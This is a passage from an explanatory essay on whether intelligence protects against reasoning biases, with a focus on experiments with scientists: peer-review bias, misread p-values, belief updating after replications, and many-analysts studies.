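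Intelligent people may be no safer from harmful mindware than anyone else. Kaj Sotala's *A Taxonomy of Bias*, a summary of Stanovich's scheme, describes psychotherapists in the 1980s who believed that if a patient thought she had been abused as a child, she had been. No evidence could count against this belief, and courts convicted several people because of it. Sotala also cites a survey of a Canadian club of Mensa, the high-IQ society, in which 44% of members believed in astrology. But people who join Mensa may differ from other people with high IQs, so the survey is weak evidence.

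The scheme classifies causes better than it classifies biases. Confirmation bias, for example, falls under both missing and harmful mindware, because a scientist may never have learned to consider rival hypotheses or may hold a belief that discourages testing.

### Which biases track intelligence

Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak published the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking (CART) in 2016. It has 20 subtests and four questionnaires on thinking habits, and the full version takes about three hours, according to *The heuristics-and-biases inventory* (2023). Stanovich gave its correlations with cognitive ability in two interviews, one with Hale (2016) and one in Beautiful Minds' *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*.

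| Skill | Correlation with cognitive ability |
|---|---|
| Reasoning about probability, scientific reasoning, judging logic regardless of belief | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| Avoiding anchoring, overconfidence and framing effects, judging informal arguments | 0.25 to 0.35 |
| Rejecting conspiracy theories | 0.34 |
| Working out expected value | 0.21 |
| Waiting for a larger reward | 0.06 |

(A framing effect is a change in someone's choice when only the wording changes, for example from "90% survive" to "10% die".)

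Intelligence seems to help most with the skills closest to a scientist's work. But some of the low figures may be too low, because a short or inconsistent test hides part of any real relationship. Psychologists correct for this with

corrected r = observed r ÷ √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

where a reliability of 1 means that a test measures without any random error. Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, gave 331 adults in Atlanta a set of conjunction problems and a standard test of fluid intelligence. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.39, with reliabilities of 0.69 and 0.81, so the corrected figure is 0.39 ÷ √(0.69 × 0.81), or 0.52.

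Whether a bias correlates with intelligence also depends on how experimenters present the problem. *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) reports seven studies in which many classic biases, including the conjunction fallacy, anchoring, framing effects and base-rate neglect, had no correlation with ability. This is compatible with Burgoyne's correlation of 0.39 because Burgoyne's participants compared "bank teller" with "bank teller and feminist" side by side, which gives an alert person a chance to notice the fallacy. Stanovich and West found no correlation in designs where each person saw only one version of a problem and the experimenters compared groups. With nothing to alert them, people of higher ability were biased as often as others. Scientists are usually in the same position, because they see their result in only one form.

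In another experiment, Stanovich and West found that ability did help with other problems, such as Wason's four cards and the choice between the trays of marbles.

### Bias towards one's own side

In most of this research, myside bias (confirmation bias in favour of one's own opinions) is almost unrelated to intelligence. In one experiment, Stanovich and West told people that a certain German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. About 78% thought the United States should ban it. Others read the same statistics about an American car, the Ford Explorer, and 51% of them thought Germany should ban it. The gap was as large among people above the median in cognitive ability as among those below it.

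Stanovich's explanation is that nobody had told the participants to set their loyalties aside. When people are told to ignore their beliefs while solving a logic problem, more intelligent people are better at doing so.

Newer studies have mostly found the same. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (2025) found no reliable association, in two studies, between myside bias and any of 15 measures of how people differ, including a cognitive reflection test. *Susceptibility to poor arguments* (2024) is a partial exception, since people who scored higher on some measures of cognitive sophistication judged fallacies less one-sidedly.

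According to Stanovich, someone with a strong myside bias on one topic may show little on another, and the bias depends more on the belief than on the person. A physicist who is scrupulous about a colleague's data could still be unfair to a theory that rivals her own. This makes general training less promising, and Stanovich puts more trust in criticism from scientists with different biases.

### Open-minded thinking

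Actively open-minded thinking might protect people from reasoning errors even if cognitive ability doesn't. It is a willingness to consider other opinions, look for evidence against one's own and put off reaching a conclusion. Researchers usually measure it by asking people how much they agree with statements such as "People should always take into consideration evidence that goes against their beliefs".

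Stanovich and Toplak, in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, report that scores on measures of this thinking style predict performance on many bias problems, often even after controlling for cognitive ability. High scorers also tend to be less superstitious, with correlations of −0.44 among university students and −0.59 in an online sample. But Burgoyne and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which a composite of thinking dispositions explained only 3% of the differences in reasoning scores after controlling for scores on the SAT, the American college admissions test.

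The scale does not predict who avoids myside bias, although avoiding it is close to the definition of open-mindedness. This may be partly a flaw in the questionnaire, since someone who agrees that beliefs should change with the evidence may be thinking of a favourite supermarket, not of their vote in the last election. Stanovich and Toplak found that the word "belief" also made religious people score lower, probably because they thought of their faith. When other researchers replaced "belief" with "opinion", the correlation between scores and religious belief shrank from −0.42 to −0.20.

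Such answers show what people think a good reasoner does, which may differ from what they do themselves. *The Ideological Turing Test* (2025) therefore proposes a behavioural measure, in which people try to argue for the other side well enough to pass as one of its supporters. A scientist could do the same with a rival's theory.

### Is there anything left to measure?

Burgoyne and colleagues found that total scores on the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking (CART) correlated at 0.695 with scores on a short test of cognitive ability, which means the two scores share about 48% of their variance. Some of the remaining 52% must be measurement error, so critics can argue that the CART is a long and expensive intelligence test.

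Burgoyne and colleagues tested this argument with a statistical model that estimates what several tests have in common and leaves out the random error in each. They estimated a correlation of 0.54 between rationality and general intelligence, and a model that treated the two as identical fitted the data much worse. The reasoning tests still had something in common after the researchers accounted for general intelligence.

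Their rationality factor was narrow, however, because it rested on three tasks and mostly reflected two of them, the conjunction problems and problems like the one about Jo the engineering student. They left out a fourth task, in which people estimated probabilities from base rates and test results, because people who did better on everything else did worse on it. The scoring may partly explain this. In one problem the right answer was 67% and the tempting one 99.5%, so somebody who simply guessed 50% would have come closer than somebody who gave the tempting answer. The three remaining tasks also used similar questions, which could have made them look more closely related than they are.

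The strongest recent evidence for the critics comes from a study of 1,570 Australian twins by Timothy Bates of the University of Edinburgh. The twins took the Cognitive Reflection Test and tests of vocabulary, number and pattern-finding, as Dolan (2025) reports in *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots*. A single general factor accounted for all the scores, and adding a separate factor for rationality did not improve the fit. Bates concluded that irrationality is "one of the best IQ tests available". *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* (2026) also found a high correlation (0.62) between a seven-item reflection test and intelligence.

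These studies make it hard to argue that the reflection test measures something other than intelligence. They provide much less evidence about the rest of rational thinking, since the test is a few puzzles that require arithmetic. It doesn't measure myside bias, for example.

Toplak, West and Stanovich (2011), in *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks*, found that the test predicted performance on other bias problems even after they allowed for intelligence. They think it measures the tendency to settle for the first answer. But they could only allow for scores on an imperfect intelligence test, which can make the reflection test seem to measure a separate skill when it doesn't. Suppose true intelligence correlates at 0.6 with reflection scores and 0.5 with bias scores, and nothing else connects the two. Reflection and bias scores will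 then correlate at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. If the intelligence test correlates at 0.8 with true intelligence, allowing for its scores still leaves a correlation of about 0.13 between reflection and bias, although there is no separate skill.

### Stanovich's reply

Psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman, who interviewed Stanovich for Beautiful Minds, objected that he had found a very strong correlation between a general factor of intelligence and a general factor of rationality. Stanovich replied that there is no general factor of rationality. He compares rationality to life stress, which researchers may measure by adding up events such as divorce, illness and losing a job. These events make up a person's stress, but researchers don't expect someone who gets divorced to fall ill as well. Similarly, someone may be good at probability and bad at waiting for rewards. Stanovich thinks a statistical method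 that looks for one underlying ability will give a misleading answer, and he now counts constructing a total score among his greatest regrets.

The reply explains why the correlations differ so much between skills. But some of his own results suggest that the skills have more in common than divorce and illness do. Scattered Thoughts' *Notes on the rationality quotient toward a test of rational thinking* (2017) reports that a short test of only probability and scientific reasoning correlated at 0.79 with the rest of the CART and remained a significant predictor alongside cognitive ability and open-mindedness.

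Both sides are probably right, but about different skills. Probabilistic and scientific reasoning overlap heavily with intelligence, while myside bias doesn't. If rationality is a collection of separate skills, as Stanovich's reply implies, then course designers have little reason to expect that teaching one skill will improve the others.

### Decisions outside the laboratory

The case that reasoning tests measure something separate from intelligence would be stronger if their scores predicted something that intelligence scores don't. The best-known evidence comes from the Adult Decision-Making Competence battery, which includes problems on framing, overconfidence and sunk costs (money or effort already spent). Wändi Bruine de Bruin and colleagues found in 2007 that its scores correlated at 0.61 with a test of fluid intelligence. As Burgoyne and colleagues report, low scores also predicted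 bad outcomes on an inventory of life events, even after the researchers controlled for fluid intelligence. Other studies linked poor scores to delinquency in teenagers and bankruptcy in adults.

Here too, an imperfect intelligence test could account for some of the extra prediction. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because people who have just gone bankrupt may be too worried to concentrate on a test. Avoiding bankruptcy also has little to do with drawing sound conclusions from an experiment.

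### Why a correlation can't show that a skill is learnable

A skill can be closely tied to intelligence and still be easy to teach. Suppose five students score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9 on a reasoning test, in the same order as their intelligence. If a lesson then raises every score by three points, the correlation with intelligence stays the same, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. Algebra is an example of such a skill, since able pupils learn it faster but hardly anyone knows it without lessons.

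The same applies to Bates's finding that genes strongly influence reflection scores. It concerns differences between people in their present circumstances, and the average score can still change. Intelligence scores are also highly heritable, yet their average rose by about 30 points over the 20th century, far too fast for genetic change to explain.

A low correlation with intelligence also does not mean that a skill is easy to teach. Stanovich finds the moderate correlations encouraging, because teachers may be able to teach other people the knowledge and habits that help intelligent people avoid a bias. He is more pessimistic about myside bias, because intelligent people have no such advantage that others could be taught.

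For scientists there is a further complication, because they differ less in intelligence than the general public does. If r is the correlation in the public and u is the spread of intelligence among scientists divided by the spread in the public, then under standard assumptions the correlation among scientists will be

r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If scientists' intelligence varies half as much as the public's, Burgoyne's correlation of 0.54 would fall to 0.31. Intelligence would then explain about 9% of the differences in reasoning between scientists, compared with 29% in the public. The rest would reflect what each scientist had learned, how carefully they usually think, and other influences that these tests don't identify.

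## Experiments with scientists as the subjects

Most of the people in the experiments described so far were students or members of the public. Scientists work with evidence for a living, so they may have learned to avoid the usual errors, or only to defend them better. Since 1971, psychologists have tried to find out which by giving scientists statistical puzzles, invented papers to review and simulated experiments to run.

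### Faith in small samples

For *Belief in the law of small numbers* (1971), Tversky and Kahneman handed out a questionnaire at meetings of the Mathematical Psychology Group and the American Psychological Association. One question described an experiment on 20 people that had confirmed the researcher's theory with a significant result (z = 2.23). Respondents had to estimate the probability that a second group of 10 people would give a significant result by itself.

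The median answer was 85%, and the right answer is about 48%. The z score measures how far a result lies from zero in units of its random error, and it grows with the square root of the sample size. If the true effect is exactly as large as it looked the first time, the second group should give a z of about

2.23 × √(10 ÷ 20) = 1.58

Tversky and Kahneman specified a one-tailed test, which detects an effect only in the predicted direction and requires a z of at least 1.645. By chance, the actual z will exceed 1.58 half the time, so it will reach 1.645 slightly less than half the time. Only 9 of the 84 respondents gave an answer between 40% and 60%.

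Another question concerned a doctoral student who had tested 40 animals, measured many things and found one surprising, highly significant difference. Most respondents sensibly advised repeating the experiment, but the median number of animals they recommended was 20, which gives the student little more than an even chance of a significant result. Tversky and Kahneman then asked them to suppose that the student had tested 20 more animals and found a smaller, non-significant difference in the same direction. The most common advice, from 30 people, was to look for an explanation for the difference between the two groups. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, so the student would have been trying to explain noise.

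The mathematical psychologists did no better than the general audience. Tversky and Kahneman doubted that research experience would help either, because researchers can nearly always think of a cause for an odd result, and so never see how much results vary by chance alone. They recommended calculating a study's power, which is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size, so that researchers don't have to rely on intuition.

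The respondents were people who filled in a form at a conference, and they may have given quick answers that they might have checked in their own work. But published studies at the time also tended to use samples that were too small. Tversky and Kahneman cite a 1962 review by the statistician Jacob Cohen, who found that the studies in one volume of a psychology journal had on average a 48% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect (d = 0.5). Researchers may have better intuitions now that journals often ask for power calculations. In 2023 Peer Community in Registered Reports, which reviews studies before anyone collects the data, approved a plan by Hong and Feldman to test the 1971 problems again.

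### Test results and p-values

The rare-disease problem comes from a 1978 study by Ward Casscells and colleagues, who gave it to 60 students and staff at Harvard Medical School. Eleven gave the right answer of 2%, and 27 said 95%. In 2014 Arjun Manrai and colleagues put much the same question to 61 people at a Boston-area hospital, and 14 got it right. About one in five succeeded each time, hardly better than the 12% of Stanford students who solved it in Cosmides and Tooby's study. Both medical samples were small and came from one city, and not all doctors are researchers. The original wording also left out how often the test catches the disease.

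Research psychologists also misinterpret p-values, their main statistical tool. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there is no real effect. In 1986 Michael Oakes showed 70 academic psychologists six false statements about a result with a p-value of 0.01, and 97% accepted at least one. Heiko Haller and Stefan Krauss repeated the exercise at German universities in 2002. All 44 psychology students, 90% of 39 researchers and 80% of 30 people who taught statistics to psychologists accepted at least one false statement. In a more extreme form of the 1971 error, 37% of the statistics teachers agreed that the experiment would give a significant result in 99% of repetitions.

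Some people may have accepted a false statement because none of the statements were true. Still, the teachers did only a little better than their students, and part of that advantage may come from who chooses to teach statistics.

### The same methods with different results

The scientists had no reason to want a particular answer to any of these problems. In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) tested what happens when scientists do have such a reason. He wrote up an imaginary experiment on whether rewarding preschool children for solving puzzles makes them less interested in puzzles once the rewards stop. Behaviourist psychologists, who used rewards in classrooms and clinics, denied that it does. He asked 75 guest reviewers for a behaviourist journal to assess the report, and 67 did.

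Every reviewer saw the same introduction and methods. Some read that the rewarded children kept their interest, which suited behaviourists. For others Mahoney swapped the labels and data for two groups of children, so that the rewards seemed to have done harm. A third group of reviewers saw no results. The average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 6, were:

| | Welcome result | Unwelcome result | No result shown |
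|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the methods | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Recommendation to publish | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |

Two other groups read ambiguous results with a discussion that favoured one side or the other. They mostly recommended rejection, whichever side the discussion favoured.

Mahoney's most interesting finding came from a typing error. The methods section described dividing eight children into groups of three, which is impossible, and the tables showed twelve children. Only 3 of the 12 reviewers who read the welcome result pointed out the mistake, compared with 10 of the 14 who read the unwelcome one.

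The groups were so small that a few different reviewers could have changed the figures considerably. The difference in the methods ratings only just reached statistical significance, and Mahoney inferred the reviewers' opinions from their work for the journal rather than asking them. The reviewers also disagreed with one another far more than they expected. They predicted agreement of 0.69 on the quality of the methods, but it was 0.03, on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. How a paper was judged therefore depended heavily on who reviewed it, as well as on its findings.

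A larger trial supports Mahoney's main result. Emerson and colleagues gave 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of a clinical trial report, one finding a benefit and the other no difference, according to *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), from the editors' association EASE. Reviewers of the positive version were more likely to recommend it and scored its methods higher, while reviewers of the other version found more errors. The reviewers had no known stake in the treatment, so their preference was for positive results in general. Neuroskeptic, a blogger for *Discover* magazine, describes a later experiment on reviewers for a psychology conference that also suggests a preference for positive results, though a smaller one than earlier studies had generally found.

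Authors also seem to prefer significant results, even before any reviewer is involved. In *The role of results in deciding to publish*, a survey by Muradchanian, Hoekstra and colleagues (2023), 65 authors said they were more likely to write up and submit significant results than non-significant ones. They may have been anticipating what journal editors want.

Allard and Clavien (2023), in *Nudging accurate scientific communication*, also found a preference for positive results, but among people who were not scientists. They recruited 736 Americans and 1,160 people in the UK online and asked them to imagine that they were journalists choosing which studies to report. The participants also preferred large samples and randomised trials. The experiment suggests that the preference for positive results doesn't come from scientific training, but it can't show whether training weakens it.

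Another famous study of reviewers is often taken as proof of prejudice, though chance explains most of it. For *Peer review practices of psychological journals* (1982), Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci took 12 papers that leading American journals had already published, replaced the authors' names and universities with invented ones, and sent them back to the same journals. Only 3 of 38 editors and reviewers noticed. Nine papers went on to a full review, and the journals rejected eight of them, often for "serious methodological flaws". That sounds damning, but these journals rejected about 80% of everything they received. If they had drawn lots at that rate, the probability of rejecting at least eight out of nine would have been

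9 × 0.2 × 0.8⁸ + 0.8⁹ = 0.44

So a lottery would have produced the same result nearly half the time. The result fits the low agreement between reviewers that Mahoney found, and by itself it is little evidence of bias against unknown universities. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias* reports a much larger experiment that tested for this bias directly. In it, 4,147 scientists from six disciplines, including astronomy and cardiology, rated abstracts that carried the names of more or less prestigious institutions and countries. There was only weak evidence that the names influenced their ratings.

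### Politically welcome conclusions

Abramowitz and colleagues (1975), in *Publish or Politic*, sent psychologists a short paper comparing the well-being of student political activists with that of other students. In half the copies, they swapped the two groups in the results and discussion. According to Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, left-leaning psychologists rated the paper higher when the activists came out better. But Abramowitz and colleagues found this effect mainly in the overall verdict on whether to publish. The reviewers' politics made little difference to their ratings on specific criteria of quality.

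Finseraas, Midtbøen and Thorbjørnsrud (2022), in *Ideological biases in research evaluations?*, asked Norwegian researchers to assess an invented randomised trial of meetings between ethnic Norwegians and newly arrived refugees. Some read that people's attitudes became more liberal after the meetings, and others that they became less liberal. The design was the same in both versions, but the researchers judged it to be better and more relevant when they read that attitudes had become more liberal. The conclusion made no difference when they assessed an invented study of robots in care for the elderly.

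In *Ideologiske skjevheter i (trygde)forskningen*, a set of slides on ideological bias in research, Finseraas interprets this as researchers judging quality by the conclusion, which is irrelevant to it. He adds that 82% of Norwegian social scientists support one of four left-wing or green parties, compared with 44% of voters. Such a lopsided profession might have few people who would notice the problem. But the researchers may also have believed, based on earlier studies, that friendly meetings usually reduce prejudice. The contrary result would then have been scientifically surprising as well as politically disappointing to them. The robot study doesn't separate these explanations, because researchers probably had no firm expectations about robots either.

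Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who said or what said*, found something similar among economists, who agreed less with a statement when it was attributed to a less mainstream thinker. The size of the drop varied by country, research area and other characteristics in ways consistent with ideological bias, although some economists may have deferred to famous names. These experiments concern how researchers evaluate other people's claims, whereas Borjas and Breznau's research links researchers' views on immigration to the analyses they chose to run.

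### When it is reasonable to distrust an unwelcome result

In 1993 Jonathan Koehler tested science graduate students on invented topics and practising scientists on both sides of the dispute over extrasensory perception. Both groups judged studies to be better when the results agreed with their existing beliefs. Among the students, the effect was larger for those with stronger beliefs. As with Abramowitz's reviewers, it was larger for general judgments, such as the overall quality of the methods, than for specific points, such as whether the random assignment was adequate.

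Koehler pointed out that some of this may be rational. A study that contradicts a well-supported belief is more likely than others to be flawed, just as a thermometer that shows 60°C in a living room is probably broken.

Bayes' rule shows how far the argument goes. Suppose one of Mahoney's reviewers is 90% sure that rewards do no harm. She thinks that 70% of studies are sound, that a sound study gives the right answer 90% of the time, and that a flawed one is no better than a coin toss. The probability that a sound study will contradict her is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and for a flawed study it is 0.5. If she then reads a study that contradicts her, the probability that it is sound is

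0.7 × 0.18 ÷ (0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.46

If the study had agreed with her, the same calculation would have given 0.79, so she is right to rate it lower because it disagrees with her. But she should also become less sure of her view about rewards, because on the same assumptions the probability that they do harm rises from 10% to 28%. A reviewer who dismisses the study and stays 90% sure is making a mistake.

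This defence applies to ratings of quality, and perhaps to the decision to check a surprising paper more carefully, since reviewers have limited time. It doesn't excuse missing the typing error, because eight children can't be divided evenly into groups of three, whatever the study found. If reviewers regularly check unwelcome papers harder, more of the mistakes that get published will be in papers that support popular views.

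### Changing one's mind after a replication

*Psychologists Substantially (but Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021) surveyed 1,096 psychologists, from graduate students upwards, twice to see whether they changed their minds. Each read summaries of up to three published findings that large teams of laboratories were testing again. The psychologists estimated the size of each effect and the probability that it was more than trivial (d above 0.1). A year or more later, they read the results of the new tests and gave their estimates again.

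McDiarmid used each person's first answers to work out what Bayes' rule required once the new data came in. The averages for the probability of a real effect were:

| | First estimate | Second estimate | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data weakened the case | 63% | 28% | 5% |
| New data strengthened the case | 68% | 80% | 97% |

The psychologists changed their confidence in the right direction, making about 60% of the required change when they should have lost confidence and about 40% when they should have gained it. If they had been stubbornly defending published findings, they would have made a larger share of the required change when gaining confidence than when losing it.

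McDiarmid looked for motivated reasoning in several ways and found almost none. Psychologists who had hoped that a finding would replicate lowered their estimates more than others when it did not, partly because they had started higher. Among people who started at the same level, the hopeful ones ended very slightly higher. Half of the participants had also rated the plans for the new studies before seeing the results. If they had been making excuses, the strongest believers would have lowered their opinion of a study after it went against them, but they showed at most a trivial tendency to do so. These participants had also predicted how they would respond to various outcomes, and they changed their minds at least as much as they had predicted. Gordon and Pfeiffer (2021) likewise conclude in a commentary, *Can scientists change their minds*, that personal investment did not undermine the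 updating.

Psychologists who considered themselves experts on confirmation bias and motivated reasoning did no better than their colleagues. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about intellectual humility did slightly better.

The gap between the psychologists' answers and the model's is harder to interpret. The model allows only for random error in the new results, so a psychologist who suspects that the new laboratories tested something slightly different has a reason to move less. McDiarmid checked this by looking only at cases where people gave the new study top marks for quality and closeness to the original. They still stopped at 17% where the model gave 4%, and at 83% where it gave 98%. But the model's answers are close to the ends of the scale, where careless or cautious answers can only pull an average towards the middle, so some of the apparent conservatism may come from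 how people use percentages.

The test was also undemanding. About 40% of the 1,820 people who began the study were missing from the final analysis. Few of those who remained are likely to have had careers that depended on the findings they read about, and participants counted as "invested" if they expressed a preference on a five-point scale. Asking the original authors would be a harder test.

### Experts and students in a simulated laboratory

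Scientists design studies as well as evaluate finished ones. In *Acquiring Expertise in Science*, Schunn and Anderson watched people plan experiments and interpret the results. The experiments were about the spacing effect, which is that people remember more after three 20-minute study sessions on different occasions than after a single hour. The participants read about two theories of why this happens, designed experiments on a computer, and saw realistic results within seconds. They could vary six things, such as the room and the interval between sessions, which allowed almost 400,000 possible experiments.

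Four of the participants were professors who studied memory, and six were professors of social or developmental psychology who had never studied it. The other 63 were psychology students, 22 of whom had not yet taken a course in research methods. If scientific skill were limited to a scientist's own speciality, the six outsiders should have worked like the students.

They mostly worked like the memory researchers. All ten professors mentioned the theories while designing their first experiment. Fewer than half of the students who had not taken the course mentioned them while designing any experiment, and many seem to have worked through the options from the top left of the screen. The professors kept their results comparable by never changing more than two background conditions from one experiment to the next, while a sizeable minority of students changed more. The professors were also about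 twice as likely to notice when the effect of one factor depended on another. Students with high SAT scores did no better at any of this than students with lower scores, so general ability is an unlikely explanation. This fits the idea that these skills are mindware.

Expertise in the subject still affected the conclusions participants drew. The computer's results clearly contradicted one of the theories, and all four memory researchers rejected it. Far fewer of the other participants did, even though the six outsiders were similarly skilled at designing experiments and ran more of them (an average of 4.8, compared with 2.8 for the memory researchers).

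The methods course helped less than the professors' performance might suggest. Students who had taken it did about half a standard deviation better on three of the six skills that Schunn and Anderson describe in detail, and no better on the other three. The instructors had given more attention to handling factors that depend on one another than to any other skill on the list, but the students did not improve at it.

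Ten professors from one department are a very small sample, and social psychology is close to the psychology of memory, so a chemist might have struggled more. The professors also differed from the students in age and motivation, and people who enjoy designing experiments are more likely to become professors. Most of the professors had no favourite theory of the spacing effect, so the study did not test how well they reason about a theory they favour.

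### Does expertise protect?

Psychologists disagree about what these results imply about motivated reasoning, which is reasoning towards a conclusion one wants. Dan Kahan, a law professor who studies how group loyalties influence beliefs about science, raises the possibility that scientists may use their critical training to protect their group's position as well as to find the truth. The danger would be greatest when a finding threatens the standing of a whole research group, because the resulting bias can pass for ordinary scientific scepticism. Honeycutt and Jussim (2020), in *A Model of Political Bias in Social Science Research*, see no reason to think that social scientists are immune to tribal loyalties and argue that political uniformity makes the problem worse.

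If expertise mainly helps people make better excuses, more expert people should be more biased. McDiarmid cites studies in which members of the public with better numerical or scientific skills evaluated political evidence more one-sidedly, and others in which such skills made no difference. But there is little evidence about scientists themselves. Mahoney, Emerson and Finseraas tested only people with expertise, so they can't show whether novices with the same loyalties would have been more or less biased. Mahoney does report that 15 Protestant ministers looked for disconfirming evidence almost twice as often as 30 scientists when solving reasoning problems, but the groups were very small and the problems didn't involve anyone's loyalties. The psychologists in McDiarmid's study made hardly any excuses, although they had every opportunity to.

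Neither the view that expertise protects scientists in general nor the view that it protects them only within their speciality fits all of these results. Schunn and Anderson's outsiders support the first view, but the statistics teachers who misread p-values contradict it. The second explains why the memory researchers were the only group in which everyone reached the right conclusion. But Mahoney's reviewers were judging work in their own field, and the parapsychologists and sceptics in Koehler's study knew their dispute well, yet both studies found a bias towards results that matched the participants' beliefs.

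A better explanation is that expertise improves scientists' reasoning skills more than it changes when they use them. Scientists can plan a sensible experiment even on an unfamiliar topic, and they can find real flaws in a paper, but whether they look for flaws depends partly on whether they like the result. Nine of the twelve reviewers who read the version of Mahoney's paper with welcome results missed an error in elementary arithmetic. They already knew the arithmetic, so another statistics course would not have helped them.

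## How scientists reason in actual research

The reviewers and professors in these experiments worked alone on problems that someone else had made up. In a laboratory, a researcher who gets an odd result can repeat the experiment or show the result to colleagues, and either step might catch an error. But a researcher with a theory to defend also has months to explain the result away. To study reasoning in practice, psychologists have recorded scientists at work, and social scientists have given many teams the same data to see whether they reach the same answer. These studies are closer to real research, but it is harder to judge whether the scientists' answers are right.

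### Laboratory meetings

For *How Scientists Really Reason* (1995), the psychologist Kevin Dunbar followed four molecular biology laboratories at an American university for about a year. He recorded their regular meetings, where one researcher presents recent results and the others comment. Scientists have to explain their reasoning aloud at these meetings, whereas published papers leave out most of the reasoning that went wrong.

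In recordings that Dunbar later analysed with Jonathan Fugelsang, more than half of the results (223 of 417) differed from what the researchers had predicted. Laboratory research is very different in this respect from Wason's 2, 4, 6 task, where students who tested examples of their own guess kept hearing "yes". A biologist who tests only what her hypothesis predicts will still often get results that differ from the prediction, so her response to them is what matters.

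When a result surprised them, the scientists usually suspected the method first. This is often sensible, since samples get contaminated and reactions fail. *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues, 2004) reports that they were initially reluctant to treat an inconsistent result as real, but often revised their theories after seeing it repeatedly. But researchers who check the method only after a surprise may miss errors in the results they expected, as Mahoney's reviewers did. The laboratories reduced this risk somewhat by including many control conditions in their experiments, which can expose a faulty method even when the main result looks right.

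Presenters' colleagues did much of the reasoning. Presenters tended to keep their first interpretation and had trouble thinking of others, but they often changed it after a colleague questioned an inference or proposed a different explanation. Two of the laboratories had the same practical problem, a protein that stuck to a filter. In one, members with varied backgrounds compared it with problems they had met elsewhere and found a solution during the meeting. The other laboratory, made up mostly of specialists in the bacterium *E. coli*, spent weeks testing possible solutions at the bench.

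Any two laboratories differ in many ways, so the filter story is only an illustration. Dunbar also had no comparison group of scientists who worked without meetings, and he could not check whether the revised interpretations were true. Laboratories that let a psychologist record them may be unusually open to criticism. But the recordings suggest that a group can supply alternative explanations that its members miss on their own, even if none of them has been trained to avoid bias.

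### One dataset and 1,253 estimates

Social scientists often have to use surveys that others have already carried out, and much of their judgement goes into how to analyse them. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) examined these judgements in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, a many-analysts study in which independent teams used the same data to test whether immigration lowers public support for social programmes. The 73 teams that finished had 161 members, of whom 83% had taught data analysis and 70% had published on the topic or a relevant method.

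1. Before any analysis, the researchers answered questions about their experience and what they expected to find. They also said whether immigration laws in their country should be tougher or more relaxed.
2. Each team reproduced an earlier study by David Brady and Ryan Finnigan, which had found no effect of immigration on support for social programmes.
3. The teams then extended that study in whatever way they thought best. They had five rounds of an international survey, from 1985 to 2016, which asked people whether the government should be responsible for things like health care, jobs and housing. They also had figures on immigration to each country.
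4. The organisers converted the teams' results to a common unit, the change in the probability that a person supports these programmes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point.

The later reanalysis by Borjas and Breznau covers 158 of these researchers, in 71 teams, and 1,253 estimates. The median team submitted 12 estimates. A tenth of the estimates were at or below −0.071, meaning that a rise in the immigrant share from 10% to 11% would reduce support for social programmes by at least about 7 percentage points. Another tenth were at or above 0.052, meaning that the same rise would increase support by at least about 5 points. Most estimates were much closer to zero. Breznau and Borjas write in *City Journal* that more than half of the models showed no clear effect, a quarter showed that immigration reduces support, and 17% showed that it increases support.

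Breznau and colleagues considered two main explanations for the spread. More expert teams might have chosen better analyses, or teams might have favoured analyses that confirmed their existing beliefs. But expertise, prior beliefs and expectations barely predicted the results, and more than 95% of the variation remained unexplained even after Breznau and colleagues had recorded every decision they could identify in each team's work. They concluded that many small choices, most of them defensible, had added up in unpredictable ways. The results resemble the throws of the player in Born's game of darts who hits all over the board.

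Analysts in other fields also reach different conclusions from the same data. The review *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* describes a study in which 70 teams tested nine hypotheses on one set of brain scans. No two teams prepared the scans the same way, and their conclusions also differed.

In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, the sociologist Per Engzell (2023) argues that the immigration study makes social science look worse than it is. He points out that the teams could choose between several measures of immigration and six kinds of social programme, so they were testing several hypotheses rather than one. It would have been remarkable if support for pensions and public housing had responded identically. Much of the variation was also between estimates from the same team. The 174 estimates in Brady and Finnigan's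 original paper were spread about as widely, and readers could see them. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, say that they wanted to recreate a common situation, in which researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it, rather than to find the best test.

Engzell's points make the 1,253 estimates less alarming, but it is still worrying that a reader of a typical paper sees one team's analysis and can't tell what another competent team would have found. The estimates varied despite the participants' training and the organisers' promise of co-authorship to everyone who finished, whatever they found.

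### Did the analysts' politics matter?

The economist George Borjas suspected that the first report had missed an effect of ideology. Breznau and his colleagues had tested whether views on immigration predicted a team's estimates after controlling for the team's methods. But if researchers' views influence their choice of methods, controlling for methods removes the effect of those views.

Suppose there are only two methods. Method A always gives an estimate of +0.02 and method B always gives −0.02. Teams that favour immigration use A three times out of four, and teams that oppose it use A one time in four. The first group's average is then

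0.75 × 0.02 + 0.25 × (−0.02) = +0.01

and the second group's is −0.01. Views on immigration clearly predict the results. But among teams that used A there is no difference between the two groups, and there is none among teams that used B, so an analysis that allows for the method will find that views don't matter.

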